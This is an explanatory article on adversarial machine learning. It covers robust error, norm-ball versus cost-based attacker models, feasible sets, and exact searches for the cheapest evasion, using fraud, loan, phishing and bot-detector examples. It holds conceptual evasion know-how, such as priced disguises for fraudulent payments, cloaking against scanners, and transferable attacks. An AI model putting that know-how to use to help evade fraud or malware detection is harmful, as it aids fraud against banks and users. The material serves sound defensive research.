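# Limits on how far an attacker can change data, and how they shape robust machine learning

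## Why attackers cannot change an input at will

Robust machine learning is the study of models that stay accurate when someone alters their data on purpose. It usually deals with classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail or malware and ordinary software. A classifier works on features, which are numbers computed from the real object, rather than on the object itself. Examples are the number of links in an email and the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the known labels of many examples. The classifier is then used on new inputs.

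The defender trains and runs the model, and the attacker alters data to cause a wrong prediction. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input to the model but not the model itself, as when a spammer misspells the words that a filter counts. In a poisoning attack, the attacker adds, removes or alters training data so that training produces a faulty model.

### Robust error and the allowed set

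Ordinary test error is the share of unseen inputs that a model gets wrong. Robust error is the same share after an attacker has had a turn at each input. Write A(x) for the set of inputs that the attacker may put in the place of x. The robust error of a model f is then

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\neq y\}\Big].$$

For each input x with true label y, the attacker searches all of A(x) for a replacement x' that the model gets wrong. The input scores 1 if there is even one such replacement among millions, and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy is one minus the average score over all inputs.

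A defender who wants low robust error trains the model by solving a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)}L\big(f_\theta(x'),y\big)\Big].$$

Here θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers and L for the loss, a penalty that grows as the prediction gets worse. For each training example, the inner step finds the allowed change that most increases the current model's loss. The outer step then adjusts θ to reduce the average of these worst-case losses. Adversarial training alternates between the two steps. For neural networks, the inner step usually follows the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. *Evaluating the Vulnerabilities in ML systems in terms of adversarial attacks* (2023) describes how this gradient comes from the partly trained model itself.

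In image research, A(x) is nearly always a norm ball, the set of all inputs within a fixed distance ε of the original. That distance can be the l∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single feature; the l2 norm, which is straight-line distance; or the l0 norm, which is the number of features changed. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and an l∞ radius of 0.3, the attacker may shift every pixel by up to 0.3 at once.

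Robust error depends on the choice of A. If A(x) contains only x, robust error equals test error. If A(x) contains every possible input, robust error is 100% for any classifier that ever gives more than one answer, because for each x some input gets a label other than the correct one for x. A carefully built spam filter and a poor one would then both have 100% robust error, and a filter that passes every message would do better than either, because it errs only on spam.

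If an attacker could change an input without limit, many of the resulting "errors" would not be errors. A spammer could replace an advertisement with a real note about lunch. The filter would be correct to let it through, and the spammer would gain nothing because the advertisement would be gone. The limit therefore has to keep the true label fixed and describe changes that an attacker could and would make.

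### What makes a change expensive

*Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) sorts the limits real attackers face into five cost factors.

Money is the most obvious limit. Spammers and phishers who want to stay off blocklists keep registering new domain names and renting new servers, and they prefer new domains because they cost less. A detector that counts servers is therefore harder to evade than one that counts domains, even if both counts predict equally well on old data.

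An attacker's changes must also leave the input able to do its job. Some websites secretly use their visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency, and one detector for such sites checks whether the page calls a particular hashing function. The attacker could delete the call, but the page would then mine no coins. Similarly, altered malware must still do its damage. A phishing page must convince the victim as well as get past the software. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) examines how people respond to phishing pages that evade detection.

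Attackers also need to avoid suspicion. An account could push some features into a harmless-looking range by posting more than 99% of users do, but posting that much would draw attention to it.

Chen and colleagues call the fourth factor monotonicity, meaning that a feature can be easy to change in one direction and hard to change in the other. If a malware detector looks at the libraries a program imports, adding redundant libraries is easier than removing useful ones. Removal is sometimes the easier direction, as with digital signatures, which are easy to strip from a file but hard to obtain from Microsoft.

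Last, an attacker who starts with a harmless file and hides something in it faces different constraints from one who starts with malware and tries to make it look harmless.

Chen and colleagues point out that all five come down to return on investment, since a change either raises what the attacker spends or lowers what the attack earns. A norm ball doesn't capture this, because it allows the same changes to every feature in both directions. They illustrate the problem with four data points and two features. A decision boundary chosen to withstand attacks within a square (an l∞ ball) classifies three of the four points correctly, with or without an attack. The realistic attacker can raise the first feature more easily than lower it and has little power over the second, so the possible changes form a lopsided rectangle. Against that attacker, the same boundary classifies only two points correctly.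 A boundary designed for the rectangle classifies all four correctly. The example was constructed to illustrate the problem, but it shows that assuming the wrong shape can reduce both accuracy and security.

### From prices to norm balls

Researchers in this field assigned costs to an attacker's changes before they used norm balls to limit them. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues objected that data-mining algorithms treat data as independent of the analyst's activities, whereas spammers, intruders and fraudsters change their data in response to the detector. They modelled classification as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with costs. A year later, in *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek dropped the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly and gave each feature a cost per unit of change. The manipulation cost is the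 attacker's total cost of turning x into x', and the budget is the highest manipulation cost the attacker can or will bear.

In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that a tiny change to the pixels of a correctly classified photograph could make a leading image-recognition network give a different label, while a person would typically see no difference. The finding was a puzzle about neural networks, and security did not motivate the work, but it set the pattern for what *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) calls the "standard" threat model, in which an attacker modifies test images and researchers count how often the model still answers correctly.

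Norm balls had good reasons to win. One number, ε, fixes the whole rule, and the rule works on any image collection without a study of who might attack it. Labels come free, because if ε is small enough every picture in the ball shows the same thing as the original and nobody has to relabel it. Two laboratories that use the same data and the same ε can compare results directly. And the inner maximisation has a cheap approximate method: step along the gradient, then pull the result back into the ball, which for l∞ only means clipping each pixel to its permitted range. A list of a spammer's options with prices attached offers none of these conveniences. (Cheap does not mean exact. Finding the true worst case in the ball is NP-hard in general, and weak searches flatter a defence. By 2018, three papers with stronger attacks had shown that 18 published defences were less robust than their authors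 had reported.)

The sharpest criticism came from inside the field. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined well over fifty defence papers that used the standard rules and asked which real attacker is bound by them. Their co-author Ian Goodfellow had helped to introduce norm-bounded attacks, and the paper records that he and his colleagues meant them as a toy problem, easy to evaluate, whose solution might carry over to other problems. It had not carried over. The paper sorts attackers by what they may submit:

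| What the attacker may submit | Example in Gilmer and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that checks the owner's face |
| Anything with a required content or function | Spam that advertises something; malware that still runs |
| Anything that looks ordinary to a person | A disguise that satisfies the guards while cameras search for banned faces |
| A given item, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated boxing match, cropped or filmed off a screen |
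| A given item, changed so slightly that nobody can tell | None found |

The norm ball fits the last row best, but still poorly. For example, shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel barely changes how it looks, but for most images it is a large change in any of these norms.

In the best-known example, which many papers used to motivate their work, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. The attacker doesn't need to be subtle and could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind also knocks them down.

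Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on the strongest defence at the time for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The defence withstood l∞ changes of up to 0.3, but when they let an attacker alter the background pixels as much as desired while leaving the digit readable, the model's robust accuracy fell to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also worked well, taking a median of six tries and no knowledge of the model. A larger ε would not solve the problem, because a ball wide enough to include these altered images would also include images of other digits, for which the original label would be wrong.

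The paper argues that many defences make systems less secure because they raise ordinary test error, and an attacker can simply submit unaltered inputs and wait for a mistake. Goodfellow dissented in the same paper. He holds that security depends on whether errors are easy to find and repeat, and that the right trade-off depends on how often an attacker is present. For one pair of image models, the defended version is the better choice only if attackers who use the assumed norm ball are present at least 7.1% of the time. Goodfellow's approach seems better, though it requires facts about attackers that few defence papers had collected.

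### How real attackers behave

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) is the most direct attempt to collect real attacks on machine learning. The researchers searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms involving AI, and found no case that stemmed from gradient-based attacks. A security company then gave them data from its working phishing detector, which in July 2022 alone had given uncertain results for some 9,000 pages. The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that attackers have known for decades.

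This is good evidence that simple methods work, but weaker evidence that nobody uses elaborate ones. Incident databases contain only what people notice and report. The phishing sample contains pages that the detector could not classify confidently, so a page that it confidently misclassified as legitimate would not appear. The researchers answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

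Later work has filled part of that gap for email. For *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues collected ten months of phishing emails that had passed every security layer at five companies and were then reported by their recipients. To analyse them, they had to build a tool that defeats cloaking, the practice of showing a harmless page to automated scanners and the real one to the victim. An attacker who cloaks has no use for a small perturbation, because the scanner never receives the malicious page. For network intrusion detection, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) still calls gradient attacks impractical, because outsiders cannot see the model's gradients or query the system, and the features constrain one another. However, it relies on earlier work for its claim that there are no real cases, and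 it reports no new incidents.

In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry between April and July 2023. Only 4.1% reported that third parties could both inspect their model and submit inputs to it, while 34.6% reported the access needed for attacks that don't use the model's internals. No queries were allowed in 36.5% of cases, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and a similar share set no limit. Just 4.8% allowed between 100 and 1,000, the range that eight of eleven published query-based attacks needed. An attack that needs 500 queries also works where queries are unlimited, so such attacks are still relevant.

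Practitioners' concerns are a poorer guide. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) notes that most attack research covers evasion, while practitioners worry more about poisoning and model theft. It adds that attacks on these systems are more frequent than many practitioners realise. The newest survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), found that respondents with a security education were more concerned about attacks, but found no significant link between concern and a machine learning education. Its twelve respondents are too few to show how common any view is, but the result suggests that concern may reflect training as much as exposure to attacks.

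Even when researchers measure an attacker's effort, they tend to count queries. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied on their own expertise, so which attack was cheaper depends on the price of the experts' time. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences published at the four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, three gave any cost in money, and none counted human labour.

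## Cost functions and budgets

The manipulation cost is a function c(x, x') of the original and the altered input, in dollars or some other unit. In *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023) require only that c is never negative and is zero exactly when x' equals x. It need not be symmetric, so raising a feature and lowering it can have different costs.

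Write F(x) for the feasible set, which is everything the attacker could produce from x at any price, and B for the budget. The affordable set is then

$$A_B(x)=\{x'\in F(x): c(x,x')\le B\}.$$

This set takes the place of A(x) in the definition of robust error.

### A payment with three prices

In slides for a conference talk, Kireev and colleagues price the changes that a fraudster could make to a payment of $267:

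| Feature | Original | Altered | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card type | Visa | MasterCard | $20 |
| Recipient's email domain | epfl.ch | gmail.com | $0.50 |
| Billing country | Italy | UK | $14 |

The paper also sets the cost of a new card at about $20, the going rate on US darknet markets at the time, and the cost of an email change at $0.20.

All three changes together cost $34.50, which is more than the fraudster's total budget of $30. Changing just the card and the country is also too expensive, at $34. The fraudster can afford to change the card and the email domain ($20.50) or the email domain and the country ($14.50).

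Only a limit on the total dollar cost describes a fraudster with $30 to spend. A separate $30 limit on each feature would allow all three changes, because none costs more than $30 by itself. A limit of two changed features would rule out making all three changes but still allow the pair that costs $34. A limit of one would exclude that pair, but also the two pairs that the fraudster can afford.

### Any successful change, or the cheapest

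Two different problems use the same cost function. In one, the attacker looks for any change within the budget that works:

$$\max_{x'\in F(x)}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\neq y\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(x,x')\le B.$$

In the other, there is no budget, and the attacker looks for the cheapest change that works:

$$c^*(x)=\min_{x'\in F(x)}c(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\neq y.$$

In the slides, switching the email domain is enough to get the payment past the detector, and it costs $0.50. A fraudster with $30 who also buys a new card spends $20.50 in total, which still solves the first problem, evading the detector within budget. The lowest cost of evasion, which is the answer to the second problem, is at most $0.50.

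An attack within budget B exists exactly when c*(x) is at most B. The robust error at budget B is therefore the share of test inputs with c*(x) ≤ B, so computing c* once for each input gives the robust error at every budget. Solving the first problem gives the robust error at only one budget.

The two problems also need different evidence. A single working attack that costs $20.50 shows that c* is at most $20.50. To claim that an attacker must pay at least $10, the defender has to rule out every cheaper attack. *Evading Classifiers in Discrete Domains with Provable Optimality Guarantees* (Kulynych, Hayes and colleagues, 2018) uses c*, or a tight lower bound on it, as its measure of a model's security.

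Early work on evasion looked for the change that minimized the attacker's cost function, whereas image research set a fixed limit on the size of the change. Kireev and colleagues keep the fixed limit so that they can reuse the training methods built for it, but they measure it in dollars instead of distance.

### From norm balls to price lists

A norm ball is the set of inputs x' that an attacker can reach when the cost function is c(x, x') = ‖x' − x‖ and the budget is the radius ε. Under the l1 norm, the cost is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, so moving any feature by one unit in either direction adds 1. Under l0, each changed feature adds 1 however far it moves. Under l∞, the cost is the size of the largest change, so once one pixel has moved by 0.3, every other pixel can move by up to 0.3 without raising the cost.

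Chen and colleagues replace the ball with a box, in which each feature j has its own limits:

$$x'_j\in[x_j-l_j,\;x_j+h_j].$$

In one method, an expert rates the cost of raising and of lowering each feature as negligible, low, medium or high. Each rating limits how far the feature can move in that direction, as a percentage of its largest value, and higher costs mean tighter limits. For example, one feature for detecting spam links on Twitter is the geographical distance covered by the chain of redirects behind a link. The cost of increasing this distance is rated negligible, and the cost of decreasing it is rated high. The limits can also vary with the input. In one example, the attacker can only raise the feature if the model scores the malicious input above 0.9, but can move it by 10% either way if the score is lower.

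The box constraint allows for some features being harder to change than others, but it sets no overall budget. It is an l∞ ball scaled separately along each feature, so changing one feature up to its limit does not reduce how far the others can change.

A weighted sum does have a total:

$$c(x,x')=\sum_j\Big(w_j^{+}\,[x'_j-x_j]_+ + w_j^{-}\,[x_j-x'_j]_+\Big).$$

Here [t]₊ is t when t is positive and 0 otherwise, so raising a feature costs w⁺ per unit and lowering it costs w⁻ per unit. Lowd and Meek's cost per unit was the same in both directions. Chen and colleagues use two weights for each feature and derive them from the box. If a low-cost feature may move twice as far as a medium-cost one, changing it by one unit costs half as much. The weakness of a weighted sum is that the cost per unit never changes, and the attacker may use the whole budget on one feature.

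Researchers can combine the two kinds of limit. Shirian and Vadaei (2026), in *Don't Waste the Noise*, attack image classifiers under a cap on each coordinate and a budget that all coordinates share:

$$|\delta_i|\le E_i\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}|\delta_i|\le b,$$

where δᵢ is the change to coordinate i and D is the number of coordinates. They set b to 4/255 and draw the caps at random around 12/255, so an attacker who pushed pixels to their caps would run out of budget after about a third of them. It then matters a great deal which pixels get the money. Three standard attacks, adapted to these limits, put 10.6% to 11.3% of their total change into the tenth of the image that most affected the model's output, which is barely more than an even spread. An attack that favoured those pixels put 19.2% to 30.4% there. On ten robust models it succeeded 2.5 to 17.7 percentage points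 more often than the best of the standard three.

The caps in this experiment are random numbers, so the results are not evidence of the limits real attackers face. They do show that a defender who adds a total budget to per-feature caps, then tests the model with a lightly adapted standard attack, will overestimate its robustness. Even the improved attack is not the worst case, because an attack designed for l1 budgets did better in a separate comparison.

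Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *TREANT*, describe the attacker by a list of priced moves instead. Each rule has the form

$$[a,b]\xrightarrow{\;f\;}_{k}[\delta_l,\delta_u].$$

Each rule has a cost k and lets the attacker add any amount between δₗ and δᵤ to feature f if f currently lies between a and b. The attacker can apply the rules in any order and repeat them, as long as the total cost does not exceed the budget. *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis* (2020) gives an example with a budget of 10. A rule that costs 5 turns the input (6, 8) into (5, 8), which changes the decision tree's answer from −1 to +1.

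Chen and colleagues claim that their constraints are as expressive as these rules, but that cannot be right for constraints that limit each feature separately. Suppose lowering either of two features by 1 costs 5, and the budget is 5. The attacker can lower either feature, but not both. Any separate limits that allow each of these changes on its own also allow both together.

The most flexible form in common use is a separate price list for each feature, with the prices added up:

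$$c(x,x')=\sum_i c_i(x_i,x'_i).$$

Each cᵢ can be a formula, a table or anything else that assigns a cost to moving feature i from one value to another. Kireev and colleagues' algorithms require the total cost to be a sum over features, although their general definition does not. A weighted sum is a special case. So are the rewriting rules, because each rule depends on and changes only one feature, so cᵢ is the lowest total cost of any sequence of rules that makes the move. (*TREANT* has a budget shared across features, which Kireev and colleagues overlook when they class it with methods that limit each feature independently.) A box also fits if every move beyond its limits costs more than the budget.

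| Form | Price of moving one feature | Separate prices for up and down | Unordered categories | Shared total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| l∞ ball | Free up to a common limit | No | No | No |
| l1 ball | One per unit | No | No | Yes |
| Box | Free up to the feature's own limit | Yes | With separate limits for each category | No |
| Weighted sum | Proportional to distance | Yes, with two weights | No | Yes |
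| Caps plus a total | Proportional to distance, up to a cap | No | No | Yes |
| Priced rules | Sum of the steps | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Added price lists | Anything | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Adding up the prices of individual feature changes overestimates an attack's cost when one purchase changes several features. A stolen British MasterCard might change both the card type and the billing country, so $20 plus $14 would be too much. Overestimating is the dangerous mistake because the defender would think an attack unaffordable when it isn't.

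### Hard cases for the definition

Card types and email providers have no natural distance between them. If a programmer numbers three card types 1, 2 and 3, the switch from 1 to 3 arbitrarily becomes twice as long as the switch from 1 to 2. The usual remedy is one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own feature, set to 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the rest. Every switch then has an l1 length of 2, even if some switches cost the attacker more than others.

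A price table avoids both problems. In the slides, the fraudster can switch from epfl.ch to three other email domains, at $0.02, $0.50 and $6. But adversarial training with gradients needs a continuous space, so Kireev and colleagues go back to one-hot encoding and charge every switch at the price of the cheapest one. The $6 switch would then cost $0.02. This is cautious, because the model trains against a stronger attacker than the real one, but the model may lose accuracy by defending against attacks that nobody could afford.

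The cost of a change can depend on the route an attacker takes. Suppose a direct switch between two email domains costs $6, while going through a third domain costs $0.52 in total. A natural solution is to define c(x, x') as the price of the cheapest route, so that no indirect route costs less. Kireev and colleagues note that the formula they use for numeric features in training doesn't guarantee this. Its unit prices depend on the starting input, so a direct move can cost more or less than the same move made in two stages.

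An attacker pays far less to change a feature temporarily than to keep it changed. For a set of home-loan applications, one cost model prices changes to official documents at $100, on the reasoning that someone can transfer a car to the applicant and take it back after the decision.

The definition works worst for a tool that the attacker buys once and uses thousands of times. Kireev and colleagues set the cost of changing the type of device that sends a payment at $0.10, because software can do it with little effort, but they don't separate buying the software from using it. If the software cost $500 (an invented figure), a fraudster would spend $0.10 per payment when disguising 5,000 payments, but the full $500 when disguising only one. The cost function c(x, x') doesn't include the number of attacks. Robust error doesn't account for it either, because it gives the attacker a new budget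 for every input.

The cost of a whole campaign would be

$$C=P+\sum_{i=1}^{n}c(x_i,x'_i),$$

where P is the price of the tool and c covers only its use. The budget then belongs to the campaign, and a fixed limit per input is no longer an accurate description. A defender who wants to keep such a limit anyway should leave P out. Kireev and colleagues argue that the defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, since a model that withstands an attacker with low costs also withstands one with higher costs. Leaving P out gives such a bound.

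### Computing the cheapest change

Kulynych and colleagues represent the attacker's options as a graph. Each node is an input that the attacker can produce. In their experiments, each edge represents a change to one feature, and its weight is the cost of that change. The cost of getting from x to x' is the total weight of the lowest-cost path between them.

Uniform-cost search finds the cheapest successful change by starting at x and examining inputs in order of cost. At each input, it checks the classifier's output and, if the attack has not succeeded, adds the neighbouring inputs to the queue. The first success is the cheapest because the search has already examined every input that costs less.

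The size of the graph makes the search difficult. For a toy bot detector with two features that can each move up to 30 steps either way, Kulynych and colleagues give a worst case of 4³⁰ nodes, or 36 years at a nanosecond per node. That figure seems to count routes rather than accounts. Two features with 61 possible values each make only 3,721 different accounts, and a search that records visited nodes doesn't need to expand the same one repeatedly. The problem is hard because of the number of features. Their actual Twitter-bot detector has eleven numeric features, each divided into 20 ranges, which allows up to about 200 trillion combinations.

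A* search reduces the work by adding an estimate of the remaining cost to the cost so far. The answer is still exact as long as the estimate never exceeds the true remaining cost. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold, makes such an estimate easy. If w holds the weights and b is the offset, the l1 distance from x to the decision boundary is

$$h(x)=\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\max_i|w_i|}.$$

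This distance allows the attacker to move through combinations of values that no real account could have. Restricting the attacker to real accounts can only raise the cost, so h(x) never overestimates it.

In a 2018 experiment on 41 bot accounts, A* examined up to 32 times fewer nodes than uniform-cost search. On average, 2.2 changes were enough to make a bot pass as human. The true minimum cost was up to 26 times the distance h(x), the standard measure of robustness. Multiplying A*'s cost estimate by five made the search about a thousand times faster. The search then guarantees only that an attack costs at most five times the minimum, although every attack found this way was in fact the cheapest. Non-linear models are harder because a safe estimate takes much longer to compute.

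By 2023 Kireev and colleagues had given up the guarantee of finding the cheapest attack to gain speed. Their greedy search always makes the change that moves the classifier's score furthest per dollar. On payment data, the median attack cost the minimum and the average was 1.8 times the minimum, but a few cost over 100 times as much as they needed to. For those payments, a defender who relied on the greedy search would overestimate the cost of evading the model by a factor of more than 100.

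Tree ensembles allow another exact method. An ensemble consists of many decision trees, each of which asks a series of questions such as "is feature 3 below 0.7?" and ends at a leaf that holds a number. The sign of the sum of these numbers decides the class. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, translate the search for the cheapest change into a mixed-integer linear program, in which a solver minimises a linear formula under linear constraints and some variables must be whole numbers. For an input whose original sum is negative, the program works like this:

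1. Each question has a variable p, which is 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. If a feature has thresholds τ₁ < τ₂ < … < τ_K, the constraint p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ p_K keeps the answers consistent, since a value below τ₁ is also below all the others.
2. Each leaf has a variable l. The leaf variables of a tree add up to 1, and further constraints ensure that the active leaf is the one to which the answers lead.
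3. With vᵢ as the number stored at leaf i, the constraint Σ vᵢlᵢ ≥ 0 forces the ensemble to change its answer.
4. The solver minimises Σ wᵢpᵢ + C, where the weights wᵢ and the constant C turn the answers into a manipulation cost.

The last step works because the ensemble's output depends only on which side of each threshold a feature lies. An attacker has no reason to move a feature further than just past a threshold, so the answers determine the minimum cost. The method also allows a different cost for each feature, and Chen and colleagues use it with separate costs for increases and decreases.

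If the solver finds that the constraints contradict one another, no successful change exists, however large. Establishing this can take a long time. Even deciding whether some input gives a positive sum is NP-complete, so a method that is fast for every ensemble is very unlikely to exist. The proof uses 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of true-or-false clauses can all be true at once. Each clause becomes a tree that outputs 1 if the clause is true and minus the total number of clauses if it is false, so a single false clause makes the sum negative.

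Kantchelian and colleagues found the running times acceptable in practice, while Chen and colleagues report that one attack can take up to an hour, depending on the size of the model. Attacks that slow may be tolerable when testing a finished model on a few hundred inputs, but they are far too slow for adversarial training.

### Error cost and search cost

Papers on robust learning also use "cost" for the harm that a wrong answer does to the defender. According to Chen and colleagues, Zhang and Evans were the first to account for this harm when training robust models, in 2018, since some errors are more catastrophic than others. Error cost depends on the true and predicted labels, while manipulation cost depends on the original and altered inputs. If a bank approves the fraudulent $267 payment, it loses the same amount whether the fraudster spent $0.50 or $34.50 on the disguise.

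One training problem can contain both:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in F(x),\;c(x,x')\le B}H\big(y,f_\theta(x')\big)\Big],$$

where H(y, y') is the harm done by answering y' when the truth is y. The manipulation cost determines what the attacker can submit, and the error cost determines which successes the defender most wants to prevent.

Search cost is the queries, computing and skilled labour an attacker uses to find an x' that works. It is not part of c(x, x'), which covers only the change itself. For example, the greedy attack of Kireev and colleagues runs the target model thousands of times, but their manipulation cost excludes those runs. Ignoring search cost is a reasonable worst-case assumption. Kantchelian and colleagues deliberately give the attacker full knowledge of the model so that their result is a lower bound on what any attacker must do.

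The two costs can be hard to separate for a real attacker. A fraudster who can test a payment only by sending it has to buy the new card before learning whether it helps. Each failed card adds $20, so the total can end up far above c*.

An attacker can also make more changes to the data to reduce the searching needed. Kulynych and colleagues took the lowest-cost successful changes against one bot detector and tried them on four other models trained on the same data, where they worked in 38% to 74% of cases. When they required the first detector to assign at least 75% confidence to its wrong answer, the average number of changes rose from 2.2 to 3.9, and the success rate on the other models rose to 84% to 100%. An attacker who can build a similar detector can therefore make one or two extra changes instead of querying the real one.

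## Feasible sets of changes

Some changes are impossible, however much money an attacker spends. A fraudster can't turn a bank account opened last week into one opened ten years ago. A network connection that uses UDP can't have TCP flags set, because those flags exist only in TCP, a different protocol.

The feasible set F(x) leaves out such inputs, and a cost function can do the same by assigning them infinite cost. As the budget grows, the set of inputs within budget grows towards F(x) but never includes anything outside it.

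An input can lie outside F(x) because nothing real has those feature values, as with the UDP connection. It can also describe something real that this attacker can't reach from x, as with the old account. Let V be the set of all inputs that could really occur, and let W(x) be what remains possible when everything the attacker doesn't control keeps its value in x. Then

$$F(x)=V\cap W(x).$$

A domain constraint is a rule that every input in V obeys. The rule doesn't depend on x, so a defender can check it when an input arrives. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* that a system that checks such rules could discard inputs that break them. Membership in W(x) is harder to check, because the defender sees the disguised payment but not the one the fraudster started from.

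### A loan application

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *Constrained Adaptive Attack*, use four kinds of rule: features the attacker can't change, lower and upper bounds, types (continuous, whole-number or categorical), and relationships between features. A loan application can contain all four. Suppose the lender sets the interest rate, the amount must lie between $1,000 and $40,000, and the term is either 36 or 60 months, as in the credit data that Simonetto and colleagues use. The monthly instalment then follows from the other three numbers:

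$$M=\frac{P\,r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}},$$

where P is the amount, r the monthly rate and n the number of months.

An attack that treats the four features as independent might produce the values in the middle column below (the figures are invented). The last column adjusts those values to give an application that an applicant could submit.

| Feature | Original | Unconstrained attack | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
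| Amount | $10,000 | $9,800 | $9,800 |
| Yearly rate | 12% | 11.6% | 12% |
| Term in months | 36 | 41.3 | 36 |
| Instalment | $332.14 | $301.50 | $325.50 |

The repair removes most of the attack, which had lowered the instalment by more than $30 and now lowers it by less than $7. If the model approved the loan because of the low instalment, it will probably reject the repaired application.

Changing the term of the original $10,000 loan to 60 months works much better. The instalment is then $222.44, far below anything the unconstrained attack tried. But no real application has a term between 36 and 60 months, so an attack that moves in small steps and stays feasible throughout will never reach the 60-month loan.

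Equations restrict an attacker far more than inequalities do. A random change to an application will often keep the amount within its bounds, but it will almost never leave the instalment equal to the value the formula gives.

Whether a rule limits the attacker also depends on who enforces it. If the lender's software calculates the instalment, a mismatch can't occur. But if the applicant enters the instalment and nobody checks it, a mismatched application is feasible, even though every honest application obeys the formula.

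### Real objects and their features

The loan's features are nearly the same as the application form. In many other systems, a program computes the features from a much larger object, and the attacker can change only that object. Researchers call the set of real objects the problem space and the set of feature vectors the feature space. In *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019), Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues write φ for the function that turns an object z into its features x = φ(z).

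Take a fraud detector that reads five summary figures from a card's recent payments. Suppose the card has made payments of $40, $50, $60 and $250, and the fraudster wants to halve the average payment. Past payments can't be deleted, but five new payments of $10 each will do it:

| Feature | Before | After five $10 payments |
|---|---|---|
| Number of payments | 4 | 9 |
| Total | $400 | $450 |
| Average | $100 | $50 |
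| Median | $55 | $10 |
| Largest | $250 | $250 |

The function φ has no inverse here. Payments of $40, $45, $65 and $250 give the same five figures as the original history, so the payments can't be recovered from the features. Some feature vectors match no history, such as one with four payments, a total of $400 and an average of $50. This attacker can only add, so the largest payment can only stay the same or rise.

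Pierazzi and colleagues use the name side-effect features for changes that the attacker didn't seek but that come with a valid edit. If δ is the change an attacker would like to make in feature space and T is the edit to the real object, the result is

$$\varphi(T(z))=x+\delta+\eta,$$

where η contains the side effects. In the example, δ lowers the average by $50, and η adds five to the count, adds $50 to the total and takes $45 off the median. Side effects can help or harm the attack. A lower median may look reassuring to the model, while a burst of small payments may look like somebody testing a stolen card.

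For software, the feature mapping φ usually has neither an inverse nor a gradient, so an attacker can't work backwards from the ideal features to a program. The attacker can instead make random edits, watch the model's score and learn which edits help, or compute the best direction in feature space and look for real edits that roughly follow it.

Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on real objects is possible only if an attack also exists in feature space under the feature-space constraints. A defender can therefore rule out attacks on real objects by proving that no feature-space attack exists, provided the constraints used in the proof allow everything that real edits can produce.

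Conversely, a feature-space attack guarantees a real attack if, for every permitted change of features, the attacker knows a valid edit that produces exactly that change with no side effects. An attacker who can set each pixel of an image separately meets this condition, but the card fraudster doesn't.

### Four conditions on a real edit

To decide which edits count as valid, Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions.

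*Available transformations* are the edits the attacker is able to carry out automatically, such as adding code to a program but not removing any.

*Preserved semantics* means that the object still does what the attacker needs. No procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically, so the definition only requires the altered object to give the same result as the original on a set of tests, which can miss some differences in behavior.

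*Plausibility* means that the object looks genuine to a person who inspects it. Checking this usually requires human judges, though an attacker may try to ensure it through how they make the edits.

*Robustness to preprocessing* means that the attack still works after ordinary cleaning steps, such as compressing an image, filtering noise from a recording or removing code that never runs. For a cleaning step A and an altered object T(z), the condition is A(T(z)) = T(z), meaning that cleaning doesn't change the altered object.

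In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) accept that edits must be possible in practice and preserve what a malicious app does, but they argue that the last two conditions, plausibility and robustness to preprocessing, shouldn't be strict requirements.

They argue that no machine-learning malware detector to date includes the supposedly trivial cleaning steps in its preprocessing. An edit that such steps would remove therefore still works against the detectors in use. Finding code that never runs is also difficult and error-prone, so removing it could damage legitimate apps.

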